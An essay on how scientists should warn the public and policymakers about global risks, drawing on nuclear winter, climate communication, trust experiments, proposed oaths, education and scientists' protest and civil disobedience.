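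Even a soundbite can include the main uncertainty. Suppose a danger will most likely cost a country 10 billion euros but has a one in ten chance of costing 500 billion. A scientist could truthfully mention only the 500 billion that it could cost, or only the most likely cost of 10 billion, but neither statement would convey the expected cost of 59 billion. In about five seconds, the scientist could instead say, "Probably 10 billion, but with a one in ten chance of 500."

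Even if a scientist qualifies a warning, an editor can cut the qualification. *The bad news bearers* (Reisz, 2008) reports that a local newspaper ran an article about Schneider under the headline "Scientist predicts Ice Age" but left out his remark that the ice age was 10,000 to 20,000 years away.

Reisz also describes scientists who put effectiveness ahead of accuracy. The epidemiologist Elizabeth Pisani and her colleagues estimated that eight million men in Indonesia were buying sex. They could get money for AIDS prevention by suggesting to the finance ministry that these men might expose millions of wives and children to HIV. A realistic figure was 16,000 women. The money may well have saved lives, but if the ministry had discovered the real number, it would have had good reason to doubt the scientists' next estimate.

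Curry (2011), a climate scientist who often criticises her field's consensus, objects in *Stephen Schneider and the 'Double Ethical Bind' of Climate Change* that scientists get into the bind only when they try to influence the public and policy. She thinks a researcher who simply explains a new result to a journalist doesn't face it. This is true of most research, but less true of a latent problem, because someone who has just found a threat to the ozone layer can hardly explain the result without alarming people. Curry's better objection is that Schneider's advice on metaphors aims more at winning support than at helping people understand.

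### Speaking as a citizen

Rees said in his 2013 speech that scientists have a special responsibility to engage with policy, but that on its economic, social and ethical aspects "they speak as citizens and not as experts". He applied this distinction in the speech by explaining the physics of carbon dioxide and then saying, as a "scientific citizen", that he supported Britain's Climate Change Act. His position is close to Max Weber's and less strict than Gottstein's, since he allows scientists to recommend a policy if they don't present the recommendation as science. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, he compared scientists to the parents of teenagers, who cannot control what their children do but ought to care.

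*Scientists should engage in policy, but it's a balancing act* (Sykes, 2013) questions whether scientists always notice when they stop speaking as experts. They get excellent training in logic but very little in recognising the limits of the evidence. For example, a biologist may argue that the world will need more food and conclude that it must grow genetically modified crops. But some hunger has political and economic causes that governments could tackle instead, and people may have other reasons for not wanting the crops. Sykes prefers to say that some of these crops may be valuable in some cases.

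She makes an exception for climate change, where she thinks scientists were right to advocate loudly while the Bush administration questioned whether people were causing it. They may not have needed the exception, because Rees's rule lets climate scientists speak as experts when they defend a finding, such as that the world is warming. The rule restricts them when they call for a policy such as a carbon tax.

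The climate scientist Michael Mann puts more weight on citizenship in *If You See Something, Say Something* (2014). The title is a slogan the US government uses to encourage people to report suspicious objects. Mann argues that scientists are citizens too and should likewise report the danger they see. Few people would disagree, but the comparison doesn't clearly extend to recommending policy, since a passenger who reports an abandoned bag does not usually tell the police how to deal with it. It is also unclear whether audiences can separate a scientist's expert statements from his views as a citizen. Someone who hears the Astronomer Royal support a law may give his opinion extra weight, however carefully he explains that he is speaking as a citizen.

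### Nuclear winter

In late 1971 the spacecraft Mariner 9 reached Mars during a dust storm that covered the planet. The astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleagues found that the dust absorbed sunlight high in the atmosphere, which warmed the air there and left the ground much colder. They applied the same physics to volcanic eruptions on Earth and got roughly the cooling that other scientists had measured, usually a fraction of a degree. In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that cities and forests burning after a nuclear war would fill the air with smoke. Sagan, Richard Turco and three others then calculated what the smoke and dust would do to the climate.

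Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear Winter*, described his team's results on nuclear war for the general public. The team's main case was a war of 5,000 megatons, with a fifth of the explosive power used on cities and industry. Sunlight at the ground fell to a few per cent of normal, too little for plants to grow. Inland temperatures dropped to −25 °C and stayed below freezing for months, even after a war in summer. Sagan wrote that most survivors would starve. The team was most surprised that a war of only 100 megatons, all exploded over cities, could be almost as bad.

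Carl Sagan's article on nuclear winter came out on 30 October 1983 in *Parade*, a magazine distributed with American Sunday newspapers. Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* reports that the journal *Science* had accepted his team's paper but did not publish it until 23 December. Millions of people therefore knew the conclusion almost eight weeks before most scientists could check the calculation. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) adds that a conference on the subject opened the day after the article appeared, and that its organisers had hired a public relations agency in April.

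Sagan told readers that the team might have overlooked something important and that the effects could be milder. But he also said that more than 100 scientists had scrutinised the results and that "the overall conclusion seems to be agreed upon". He left out a limitation that the *Science* paper mentioned. The model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, without winds to carry heat from the oceans to the land. The paper estimated that this heat might make the cooling about 30% smaller in the middle of the continents.

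More detailed models soon produced milder results. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Schneider, who would describe the double bind three years later, published calculations with a three-dimensional model of the atmosphere. They wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the most apocalyptic conclusions now had "a vanishingly low level of probability", although they still expected serious damage to the world's food supply. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate* (Ross, 2025) similarly reports that large government-funded studies in the 1980s softened the most extreme predictions of freezing but supported the general warning.

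The physicist Edward Teller, of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, called Sagan a "propagandizer". He did not deny that a nuclear war might cool the Earth but argued that nobody knew enough to be sure. In March 1985 Sagan told a congressional hearing that he would give the Pentagon's survey of the subject a "D" if one of his students had written it. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, replied, "I didn't hear a word of science." According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on 'Nuclear Winter' Study*, the Pentagon accepted that a nuclear war could cause a deep freeze but saw no need to re-examine its strategy.

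Perle was partly right by Rees's rule, because knowing about smoke does not make anyone an expert on nuclear strategy. But Sagan's complaint did not require much expertise, since any citizen could reasonably ask why the Pentagon had acknowledged a danger to civilisation and changed nothing.

The effect of the publicity is hard to determine. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, treats Sagan's article as one of two media events that autumn. The other was *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, which about 100 million Americans watched three weeks after the article appeared. This makes the article's effect on public opinion difficult to separate from the film's. Mikhail Gorbachev later said that research on nuclear winter had encouraged him to act, but politicians' accounts of their own motives are not always reliable.

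Sagan had good reasons to go to the public, since the danger concerned everyone and governments had shown little interest in looking for it. He had much less reason to do so before the paper came out, because the weapons had existed for decades and waiting eight weeks would have weakened the warning very little.

Sagan issued another warning in January 1991, when Iraq was threatening to set fire to Kuwait's oil wells. He said the smoke might rise high enough to damage harvests in South Asia. Iraqi troops burned more than 600 wells, but most of the smoke stayed low and the effects were largely confined to the region. Sagan later listed the warning among his mistakes.

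### What researchers know now

Much of the argument about nuclear winter is still about how high the smoke would rise. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but smoke that reaches the stratosphere can stay there for years. Burning oil wells are an imperfect test, because a burning city could produce a much stronger column of hot air.

University researchers returned to the subject in 2007. Ross reports that in their models, a war between India and Pakistan would cool the world enough to do harm, though not enough for a full nuclear winter. Even with today's smaller arsenals, a war between the United States and Russia could cause cooling as great as in the last ice age. According to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, the cooling in such models starts within weeks and is worst two or three years after the war. Scientists at the American weapons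 laboratories think these results are probably too severe, mainly because they expect less soot to reach the stratosphere.

In 2021 Congress asked for an independent review. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) proposes four wars for researchers to study, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 nuclear explosions. Many older studies had assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than now exist, and some had assumed that countries would use their entire arsenals. The committee thinks they would more likely use about half. It ran no models, left out radioactive fallout at Congress's request, and did not estimate the effects of any of the four wars.

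The committee found that the largest gaps in knowledge concern fires and human behaviour. Researchers don't know how much flammable material a modern city contains, how rubble burns, or how much soot it produces. They also can't predict how governments and markets would respond to failed harvests. The committee wants different groups to model the same wars and compare results, as climate scientists already do. At the launch, committee members asked researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

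More than forty years after Sagan's article, most researchers agree that enough soot in the stratosphere would cause dangerous cooling, but they disagree about how much soot a particular war would put there. Sagan correctly identified a serious danger that nobody had noticed, but he was wrong to suggest that only details remained to be settled.

Ross thinks institutions explain much of the disagreement. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly find severe effects, while the weapons laboratories, which benefit from an aggressive nuclear policy, mostly emphasise the uncertainties. This pattern is a good reason to check the laboratories' assumptions carefully, but it is not evidence of how much soot a burning city produces. Ross also accepts that the scientists who first raised the alarm were not politically neutral.

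In 2026 the climate scientists Alan Robock and Lili Xia argued that scientists have a responsibility to explain the full risks of nuclear war to policymakers and the public, according to the Rutgers Climate and Energy Institute's *Willful Ignorance of the Global Impact of Nuclear War*. These include the milder possibilities, which some people would rather not discuss. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nuclear winter* (2026) asks whether it is moral to study wars too small to cause a nuclear winter, since the results might make such wars more likely. The worry is reasonable, but scientists who avoided the subject for this reason would be putting effectiveness ahead of honesty, and governments would probably ask the weapons laboratories instead.

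### How trust responds

Scientists often worry that the public will stop trusting them if they speak up. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 71,922 people in which trust was fairly high, averaging 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. About 83% agreed that scientists should communicate with the public about science, and 52% wanted them to be more involved in making policy, while 23% opposed scientists actively advocating particular policies.

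These answers are encouraging for scientists who want to speak, but people who say they welcome advocacy may be imagining a scientist who agrees with them. Cologna and colleagues also caution that even a small minority who distrust scientists could affect how governments use evidence. Experiments are a better guide to how people react to a scientist who takes sides.

John Kotcher and four colleagues ran one such experiment in 2014, published in 2017. They showed 1,235 Americans a short biography of an invented scientist, Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook post by him. In the mildest, he only reported a finding. In three others he described the risks, discussed the pros and cons of several policies, or urged people to act without saying how. In the last two he called for a specific policy, either limits on carbon dioxide from power plants or more nuclear power plants. Pacific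 Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports that his credibility suffered only when he supported nuclear power. Trust in climate scientists in general did not differ significantly between the versions.

The experiment could have missed a small loss of credibility. If the groups were the same size, about 206 people saw each post, and the margin of error for the difference between two posts was about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's ratings vary). Reactions to one post by a stranger are also weak evidence about a real scientist who campaigns for years and makes enemies. In a commentary quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but said nobody should mistake them for "a green light".

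Kotcher's team tested only two specific policies, so it is hard to say why nuclear power was different. The most likely explanation is that it was more controversial. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) examined this on several topics by comparing scientists who gave only information, supported an uncontroversial solution or supported a controversial one. If controversy reduces scientists' credibility, the options rule protects them most on the subjects where people disagree most.

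A scientific journal that endorses a political candidate can lose the trust of the opponent's supporters. *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020. Floyd Zhang, then at Stanford, later ran an experiment with more than 4,000 Americans, in which a randomly chosen group read about the endorsement and the rest read about the journal's new design. Trump supporters who read about the endorsement considered *Nature* less well informed and more biased, and they were much less likely to request its COVID-19 articles when Zhang offered them. Biden supporters' trust hardly changed, and the endorsement had little effect on participants' opinions of the candidates.

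*Nature*'s political endorsement also damaged trust in other scientists. Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin, in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, describe the fall in Trump supporters' trust in *Nature* as large and the fall in their trust in American scientists as considerably smaller. In an earlier experiment, which its researchers describe in The Conversation's *When scientific journals take sides during an election*, such endorsements also reduced trust in science, most of all among conservatives. People whose trust fell also said they were less likely to follow health advice such as wearing a mask.

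On this evidence, *Nature*'s endorsement gained Biden almost nothing and lost the journal readers for its pandemic research among people who may have needed it. Someone who wants to protect the public from a global risk has to care about these effects, although the editors could reply that, as a matter of integrity, a journal should say what it believes about an election that matters to science regardless of them.

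Scientists who post their politics online also seem to lose credibility. In 2024 the economists Eleonora Alabrese, Francesco Capozza and Prashant Garg reported experiments in which Americans rated invented academics with different political views. Participants found the politically neutral academics the most credible. The stronger an academic's political posts, the less participants believed the academic, especially participants who supported the other side.

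Scientists can usually inform the public, and often support a policy, without losing much trust, but they lose a lot more if they support a candidate. A policy can also become partisan. If a carbon tax goes from being an ordinary proposal to being one party's main promise, a scientist who has supported it all along will look partisan to many people. None of these experiments tested stronger forms of protest, such as civil disobedience.

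### Speaking outside one's field

Gottstein and Matz complain that the media listen to Nobel laureates on subjects they know little about. Linus Pauling is the usual example. He won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1954 and the Peace Prize for 1962, after campaigning against nuclear tests. From 1970 he told the public that large doses of vitamin C would prevent colds, and later promoted it as a treatment for cancer. Trials at the Mayo Clinic found no benefit for cancer patients, but by then many people had bought the vitamin.

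Pauling wasn't an expert on fallout or vitamin C. His warnings about fallout relied on measurements and genetics that specialists broadly accepted, though they argued about the number of victims, while his claims about vitamin C went well beyond what medical researchers had shown. A Nobel laureate's fame can draw attention to what specialists have found, but a laureate who contradicts them still needs better evidence than theirs.

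Many open letters are of the first kind. Gleick, in *From Scientists to Policymakers*, lists about a dozen, including a 2016 letter in which 376 members of the US National Academy of Sciences, 30 of them Nobel laureates, warned against leaving the Paris climate agreement. Most of the laureates had presumably never studied the climate, but they could judge whether their colleagues' methods were sound. Rees would say, though, that they spoke as citizens on whether to stay in the agreement. The United States left despite the letter, and Gleick admits that nobody knows whether such letters influence policymakers or merely make scientists feel better.

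Mark Maslin, a climate scientist whom Reisz interviewed, warned that researchers who stray too far from their speciality lose "the credibility that makes you worth listening to in the first place". But scientists can also misjudge subjects close to their own field. Rees recalled in his speech that a previous Astronomer Royal had dismissed space travel as "utter bilge" in the 1950s.

### Understating a danger

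Scientists who fear for their reputation may also make a danger sound smaller than it is. Reisz gives the example of the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking, which called it a health hazard important enough to warrant "appropriate remedial action". Scientists learn to recognize such phrases as understatement, but other people take them at face value, so a smoker could read the report and keep smoking.

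Sagan thought studies of nuclear weapons had a long record of underestimating or missing harmful effects. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that was about twice as powerful as its designers expected. The wind changed, and radioactive fallout fell on people living more than 200 kilometres away. Nobody realised until the 1970s that large nuclear explosions could damage the ozone layer. Sagan concluded that when billions of lives are at stake, a cautious scientist should not assume that things will turn out better than the calculation. There is no reason to assume they will turn out worse either. Errors can be large in either direction, and Sagan's own calculation turned out to be too gloomy.

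Some evidence suggests that climate scientists have tended toward understatement. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues compared earlier predictions with what had happened since and found that several had been too low, though a few had been too high. They called the tendency to understate "erring on the side of least drama" and suggested that scientists associate dramatic results with a loss of objectivity. This fits the fear of overstatement that Oreskes found in her interviews.

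The IPCC's sea level projections show how scientists can understate a risk without saying anything false. Its 2007 report projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The report said that this range left out any further acceleration of ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because too little was known to estimate it. People who saw only the numbers could easily take 59 centimetres as the worst case. The next report, in 2013, included an estimate of this effect and gave a range of 26 to 82 centimetres. In 2007, a scientist with ten seconds on television would have done better to say "perhaps half a metre, and more if the ice sheets speed up".

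## What does the duty to teach involve?

Teachers have weeks to explain the uncertainties that a soundbite leaves out. Gottstein and Matz want teaching to prepare future leaders, since each generation has to learn what its parents knew. Nobody can predict which students will become leaders, so in practice this means teaching nearly everyone.

Many of the facts students learn will be out of date by the time they can use them in their work. Someone who studied the ABM Treaty at school in 1984 and joined a government in 2010 would have found that the United States had left the treaty eight years earlier. Knowing how to read a probability, or how to tell whether a treaty can be enforced, would have stayed useful for longer.

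Gottstein and Matz mention only the young, but the duty makes little sense unless it also covers future scientists and working scientists. Students who become scientists may discover or create a danger, so they also have to think about the consequences of their own work. Working scientists often know little about a global risk outside their field. The argument from ability depends on scientists knowing enough to be useful, and many of them would first need to be taught.

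### Schools and universities

Climate change is the global risk best established in schools. In 2022, New Jersey became the first American state to require lessons on it at every level of school and in most subjects. Courses on catastrophic risks in general are rarer, and most are at universities. At Chicago, the astrophysicist Daniel Holz and the sociologist James Evans have taught one called "Are We Doomed?", and at Stanford, the physician Stephen Luby and the historian Paul Edwards have taught "Preventing Human Extinction". Both pair a natural scientist or doctor with someone who studies society, much as Gottstein and Matz would want, but they reach only students who choose them.

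The United Nations has supported teaching about nuclear weapons for decades, with modest results. A world congress on disarmament education made numerous recommendations in 1980, but little came of them, according to a study published by the United Nations (2002). Government experts from ten countries, including Egypt, India, Japan and Mexico, unanimously adopted the study, which contained 34 recommendations to governments, UN bodies, universities, mayors and religious leaders. Most of the existing material was in English and written for people who already knew the subject, so the experts wanted simpler versions in more languages. They also recommended training for teachers, a central website and fellowships, and asked governments to train scientists and engineers in the treaties relevant to their work. They favoured role play, in which pupils argue from another country's point of view.

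The UN General Assembly (2024) lists twelve earlier resolutions on disarmament and non-proliferation education, one every two years since 2000. It is harder to say how much teaching has resulted. The United Nations' *Disarmament and non-proliferation education* (2024) prints replies from 13 governments about what they had done, whereas 25 had answered the survey for the original study. Late replies were published only online, so interest may not have fallen by half. India reported a three-week course for 24 young diplomats, El Salvador said that 12 of its officers had attended training, and Japan had given $10 million for a youth fund. These efforts mostly reach diplomats and soldiers, and the number of participants does not show what they learned.

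### Teaching scientists

Two organisations close to the Pugwash Conferences teach people at the start of their careers. Student Pugwash began in the United States in 1979 to get students to discuss the social effects of science, and an international network of Student and Young Pugwash groups now holds its own meetings. The International School on Disarmament and Research on Conflicts (ISODARCO), which Edoardo Amaldi and the physicist Carlo Schaerf founded in Italy in 1966, runs short residential courses on arms control. Such schools are one way to produce the independent experts Amaldi wanted.

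Older scientists are harder to teach because they are used to being the experts. The US National Academy of Sciences managed to teach some of them in the spring of 1984, when its arms-control committee, CISAC, held a two-day tutorial just before the Academy's annual meeting. According to Gottstein's history, more than 200 members came and studied recent developments in long-range missiles and missile defence, as well as every current nuclear treaty and proposal. Two more seminars followed at the next annual meetings, one on missile defence and one on how to stop a crisis from becoming a nuclear war.

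Members of the National Academy of Sciences had asked for the tutorial, which must have helped. Its background paper grew into the Academy's *Nuclear Arms Control* (1985), which was sent to members, Congress, officials and the press. The book sets out the opposing arguments in each dispute and makes no recommendations. The committee tried to leave out extreme arguments, which would have discredited a position unfairly, and compromises that would have hidden the disagreement. This approach applies the options rule to teaching, and it suited an audience that included both supporters and opponents of new weapons. The Academy's main evidence of success is that members liked the paper. Some were presumably better informed when journalists next called them, but the fact that they liked it is only weak evidence of this.

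### An oath for scientists

Several people have wanted young scientists to make a promise as well as take a course. In 1968 the philosopher Karl Popper suggested an undertaking for science students modelled on the Hippocratic oath, which originally bound apprentices rather than qualified doctors. Students would promise to help knowledge grow, to respect their teachers and others in science, and to put loyalty to humanity above both. Popper thought that pure scientists had once had only a duty to the truth beyond the duties everyone has, and that this happy time was over.

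Joseph Rotblat called for a voluntary oath in his 1995 Nobel lecture and later endorsed the pledge written by Student Pugwash, which is reprinted in UC Davis' *Some Pledges for Scientists and Engineers*. The pledge's central promise is "I will not use my education for any purpose intended to harm" people or the environment. This covers only intended harm, so it does not, for example, rule out making a virus more contagious in order to study it, even if doing so is reckless. A second promise, to consider the ethical implications of one's work before acting, partly addresses this gap.

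In 2001, the biologist John Sulston wanted scientists to take an oath to cause no harm and to be wholly truthful in public, partly so that they could point to it when an employer wanted them to keep quiet. The oath alone would not have protected their jobs, so it would have needed safeguards like those in *A Code of Ethics on Arms R&D for Scientists and Engineers* (Paldy, 2015), a paper for an ISODARCO seminar in China. Paldy proposes a code against work that violates arms-control treaties, together with an objective review process and protection for people who report violations.

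The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) found sixteen oaths for scientists or engineers proposed during the twentieth century, most after 1970. At a meeting it held in 2000, critics said an oath would make scientists look good without changing what they did. Others feared people would use it to suppress research, for example on stem cells. Some scientists would refuse any oath on principle, and agreement on the wording was unlikely.

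A vague oath could justify both the fear that an oath would do nothing and the fear that it would do too much. Most signatories might forget it, while a hostile politician could quote it against a laboratory. Irving Lerch of the American Physical Society recalled that the last American experiment with oaths for scholars, in the 1950s, was an attempt to purge universities of socialism. He also pointed out that work one group considers constructive is exploitation to another. Lerch preferred to make ethics part of every scientist's education.

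The AAAS committee dropped the idea in 2001. Its chairman told Farrar, a reporter for the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, that there was "such tepid interest in it" among scientists. One speaker had already collected 101 codes of ethics, so the idea did not fail for lack of wording. Rotblat replied that thousands of young scientists had signed the Student Pugwash pledge.

Experiments can partly test whether oaths change behaviour. In 2024 Janis Zickfeld and colleagues reported one in which more than 21,000 British and American participants played a game that let them cheat on their taxes for real money. Ten of the 21 honesty oaths they tested clearly raised compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. So the critics were too quick to assume that oaths do nothing. But the participants swore the oath minutes before they had the chance to cheat, and they knew exactly what it forbade. A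 student who signs a pledge at graduation may face the hard decision twenty years later, in a laboratory where the work is divided into small tasks that look harmless.

More specific promises make clear what scientists are committing to, but some scientists might be unable to make them. Scientists for Global Responsibility, a British group, proposed a climate oath to overcome self-censorship (SGR, 2021). It commits scientists to explain the evidence, change their own behaviour, hold their organisations to account and speak out on the 1.5 °C and 2 °C targets. A climate scientist who follows the options rule and thinks that governments should choose the targets might have to decline to sign.

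### What lessons change

Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, wrote in his foreword to the United Nations study that "what we know little about, we care little to do anything about". If he was right, teaching should raise knowledge, and knowledge should lead to concern and then to action. The evidence is weaker for each successive step, and all the studies cited here are about climate change.

Lessons on climate change and health do raise pupils' knowledge of the subject. *Child Centred Approach to Climate Change and Health Adaptation through Schools* reports a trial in 60 secondary schools in Bangladesh with almost 3,300 pupils, mostly about 12 or 13 years old. Researchers randomly chose the districts where teachers would use a manual on climate change and health, while pupils in the other districts received only a leaflet. Six months later, the pupils taught from the manual scored about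 17% higher on a 30-question test, after adjustment for earlier scores. The trial was large and the result is convincing, but it shows only that the pupils could answer the questions.

Many trials in schools are too small to provide much evidence. *New Jersey Leaves No Bite Behind* describes a course on climate change and food waste for pupils aged 10 and 11. The researchers matched four schools in two pairs and randomly chose one in each pair to have the lessons first. Even if the lessons had no effect, both chosen schools would do better than their paired schools one time in four by chance. Testing more pupils in the same four schools would not solve this problem, because a good teacher or a flooded street affects a whole school at once.

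Concern seems to rise too. *Preaching to the choir or composing new verses* followed American biology undergraduates through a semester that included a section on climate change. The share who were "very" worried rose from 43% to 58%, and in one year's class the share who called the issue personally important rose from 60% to 80%. There was no control group, so the news may have caused some of the increase. *Climate change and health* found that medical students at Ulm in Germany knew more about the subject after a course on it, were more concerned, and believed more strongly that they could do something about it. These students had chosen the course from a list, so they were an unusually willing audience.

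The step from knowledge to action is the weakest. According to a review, *Considering the role of behaviors in sustainability and climate change education*, the correlation between what people know about climate change and how they behave ranges from weak to negative. This does not show whether teaching works, because people who know a lot may have concluded that their own habits hardly matter. Children can also change little, because they do not choose the family's car or heating.

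But they can talk to the people who do. In 2019 Danielle Lawson and colleagues reported an experiment in North Carolina in which some classes of 10- to 14-year-olds studied climate change and interviewed their parents about it. Those parents became more concerned than parents in the control group, and fathers and conservatives changed the most. This is encouraging because Gottstein and Matz expected the benefits to take a generation.

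Very few studies last long enough to test whether teaching has the lasting effects that educators hope for. Eugene Cordero and colleagues questioned 104 graduates of a year-long climate course at San José State University at least five years after they took it. The graduates described changes in their lives that would save nearly three tons of carbon dioxide each per year, and gave the course much of the credit. But they had chosen to take the course and to answer the questions, and they were reporting on their own behavior. The effect on future leaders would be even harder to test. If one pupil in 100,000 eventually becomes a minister, a trial that split a million pupils into two equal groups would produce about five ministers in each, some forty years later. Nobody is likely to run such a trial, so the case for preparing future leaders will have to rest on common sense.

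Applying any of this directly to nuclear war would be rash. A pupil who worries about the climate can at least waste less food, but no comparable personal action reduces the threat of nuclear missiles.

### Fear and indoctrination

In 1983 the Union of Concerned Scientists and the largest American teachers' union published *Choices*, a set of lessons on conflict and nuclear war for pupils in their early teens. *The Washington Post* called it political indoctrination. President Reagan told a rival union that such guides seemed meant to frighten and brainwash children.

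The usual reply to the objection that teaching about global risks frightens children is that they are frightened already. In a 2021 survey by Caroline Hickman and colleagues of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change and 56% agreed that humanity was doomed. A teacher can truthfully tell them that mainstream climate science does not predict the end of humanity, so an accurate lesson may calm some pupils while it alarms others. The reply is weaker for a seven-year-old who has never heard of nuclear weapons. According to the UN study, different groups need different teaching.

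More worry is also not always harmful. Someone who learns of a real danger ought to be somewhat worried, but worry becomes harmful when she cannot sleep or gives up. A survey that measures only how worried people are cannot distinguish reasonable worry from harmful worry. It is a little troubling, though, that the American undergraduates became more worried without becoming more hopeful. Before the course, 58% thought people could reduce climate change but might not do so, and this hardly changed. *A randomized controlled trial of the effect of a nature-based intervention* (Glynn, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) measured both Irish teenagers' anxiety about the environment and their ability to act. More trials should measure both, preferably with lessons on the frightening subjects themselves.

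On indoctrination, the UN study says that pupils should learn "how to think rather than what to think". Yet its other aims include encouraging attitudes that promote peace, and its ultimate goal is complete disarmament. The experts do not say what a teacher should do if a pupil thinks hard and concludes that nuclear weapons have prevented a world war, which would meet the first aim but perhaps not the others.

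German teachers have had a workable way to handle controversial subjects since 1976, when the Beutelsbach consensus set out principles for political education. They may not overwhelm pupils with an opinion, and they must present as controversial whatever is controversial in scholarship or politics. They need not invent a controversy where the evidence is clear, so they can teach as fact that carbon dioxide warms the planet and present a carbon tax as one of several policy options.

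An English court made a similar distinction in 2007, after the government sent Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* to secondary schools and a school governor sued. The judge found the film broadly accurate but politically partisan, with nine departures from the scientific mainstream. One was the suggestion that the sea might soon rise by about six metres, a rise that scientists expected to take millennia. He allowed schools to show the film if teachers also had notes explaining where it overstated its case.

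## Is it enough to inform?

Advice, warnings and lessons supply information, so they help only if a lack of information is stopping people from acting. Critics use the term "deficit model" for the belief that this lack is the main obstacle. In *A privilege to know, a duty to act*, Elliott (2026) says scientists have relied on this model relentlessly, while the oil and gas lobby had more influence than decades of evidence. Elliott once ran the Royal Society's international work and now works with scientists who protest. She wants outreach, advocacy and sometimes disruptive protest to become part of scientists' jobs in every discipline.

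The World Scientists' Warnings seem to support her argument. In the first, a leaflet published in 1992, the Union of Concerned Scientists warned that people and nature were on a collision course. *Academic Activism and the Climate Crisis* (Fossen, 2025) gives the number of signatories as 1,700 for that warning and more than 15,000 for the "Second Notice", which the ecologist William Ripple and colleagues published in 2017. More than 11,000 scientists signed a further warning in 2020, about the climate alone. Ripple's group has since published yearly reports with a short list of authors, and in October 2025 it found that 22 of the planet's 34 "vital signs" were at record levels.

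The Second Notice compared nine measures of environmental stress before and after 1992. Cottey (2022), in *Scientists' warnings and adequate response*, points out that nearly all had kept worsening at about the same rate. The exception was the release of ozone-destroying gases, which had dropped sharply.

We cannot tell from these trends what would have happened without the warnings. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, their policies were expected to lead to warming of 3 to 3.5 °C by the end of the century. By 2025 the UN's estimate had fallen to 2.8 °C. Cheap solar power explains much of the fall, so the warnings can explain only part of it. Warming of 2.8 °C is also still far above what governments promised.

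The deficit model fits latent problems fairly well. Nobody could have restricted CFCs to protect the ozone layer before Molina and Rowland explained the danger, and some Brazilian mayors began sending tax reminders after a presenter told them that the letters worked. But climate change was no longer latent by 1992, when governments signed a treaty to prevent dangerous interference with the climate. A minister who has heard the warning from 1,700 scientists and done little will probably not do more after hearing it from 15,000.

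Elliott also argues that scientists who stay neutral give in to whoever defends the status quo. This may be true of those who only publish measurements, but a good survey of options includes doing nothing and describes its consequences. Her charge of inconsistency is harder to answer, because senior academics who call climate protest too political have made public statements about Brexit and cuts to research funding, which are also political. At most, they can reply that they know more about research funding than about energy policy.

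### A strike by climate scientists

In *The tragedy of climate change science*, Glavovic, Smith and White (2021), three researchers in New Zealand and Australia, propose something close to a strike. They start from an unwritten contract under which the public pays for science and the results help society. They think scientists have supplied the knowledge and governments have failed to use it. Governments agree that the science is settled, yet global carbon dioxide emissions rose by 67% after the IPCC's first report in 1990.

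Glavovic and colleagues think that carrying on as before ignores thirty years of evidence that reports do not produce enough action. They also think that more social science and advocacy would not work in time. They therefore call for an end to IPCC assessments after the sixth, and for a moratorium on research that only documents warming and failed adaptation, until governments act in good faith. During the moratorium, researchers would work on exposing the broken contract between science and society.

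Their best evidence is the pandemic. In 2020 governments closed schools and borders on the advice of scientists who knew far less about the new virus than climatologists know about carbon dioxide. Uncertainty alone therefore cannot explain why governments do so little about the climate. The proposal also comes from within climate science, since Glavovic had helped to lead the sea-level chapter of an IPCC report.

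A strike works when somebody with power needs what the strikers withhold. Ministers negotiate with train drivers because commuters cannot get to work, but a government that ignores the IPCC's reports would hardly notice their absence, and some governments would welcome it. The people who do use the reports would lose out. If researchers had stopped in 2007, engineers deciding how high to build a sea wall would still have only the IPCC projection that left out faster ice flow. The Dutch Supreme Court also relied on the reports in 2019, when it upheld an order for the government to cut emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level.

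The proposal also lacks a test for when governments have done enough. Without one, the moratorium could last forever, or it could end after a single encouraging speech by a new prime minister. Glavovic and colleagues expected readers to ask for more detail and whether scientists have a duty to keep using public money to improve knowledge. They thought the harm to researchers would be brief. Their colleagues mostly carried on working, and the IPCC began its seventh assessment in 2023 and two years later chose 664 authors from several times as many nominees.

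### Breaking the law in a lab coat

In *Civil disobedience by scientists helps press for urgent climate action* (2022), Capstick, Thierry and colleagues noted the same failure and recommended peaceful lawbreaking. Their examples include pasting scientific papers on government buildings and blocking a bank that finances new oil and gas fields. In April 2022, around 1,000 scientists in more than 25 countries had demonstrated for stronger climate action, according to Inside Climate News' *Scientists Again Call for Civil Disobedience To Spur Climate Action*. Police arrested several for blocking traffic or locking themselves to bank entrances and the White House. Many of the protesters belonged to Scientist Rebellion, an international network of academics.

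Capstick and colleagues argue that civil disobedience is effective. After Extinction Rebellion blocked parts of London in April 2019, the British Parliament declared a climate emergency. In a comparison of campaigns against fossil-fuel projects around the world, those using civil disobedience were also more likely to succeed, even after accounting for their other tactics. But campaigns that could find people willing to risk arrest may have had more support to begin with.

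The British case is also mixed. Parliament's declaration of an emergency had no legal force, but the target of net zero emissions by 2050 became law that June. The government had asked its official advisers about such a target in October 2018, six months before the London protests, and they recommended it the day after the declaration. The protests may have made the target easier to adopt, but the advisers supplied the analysis through the usual process.

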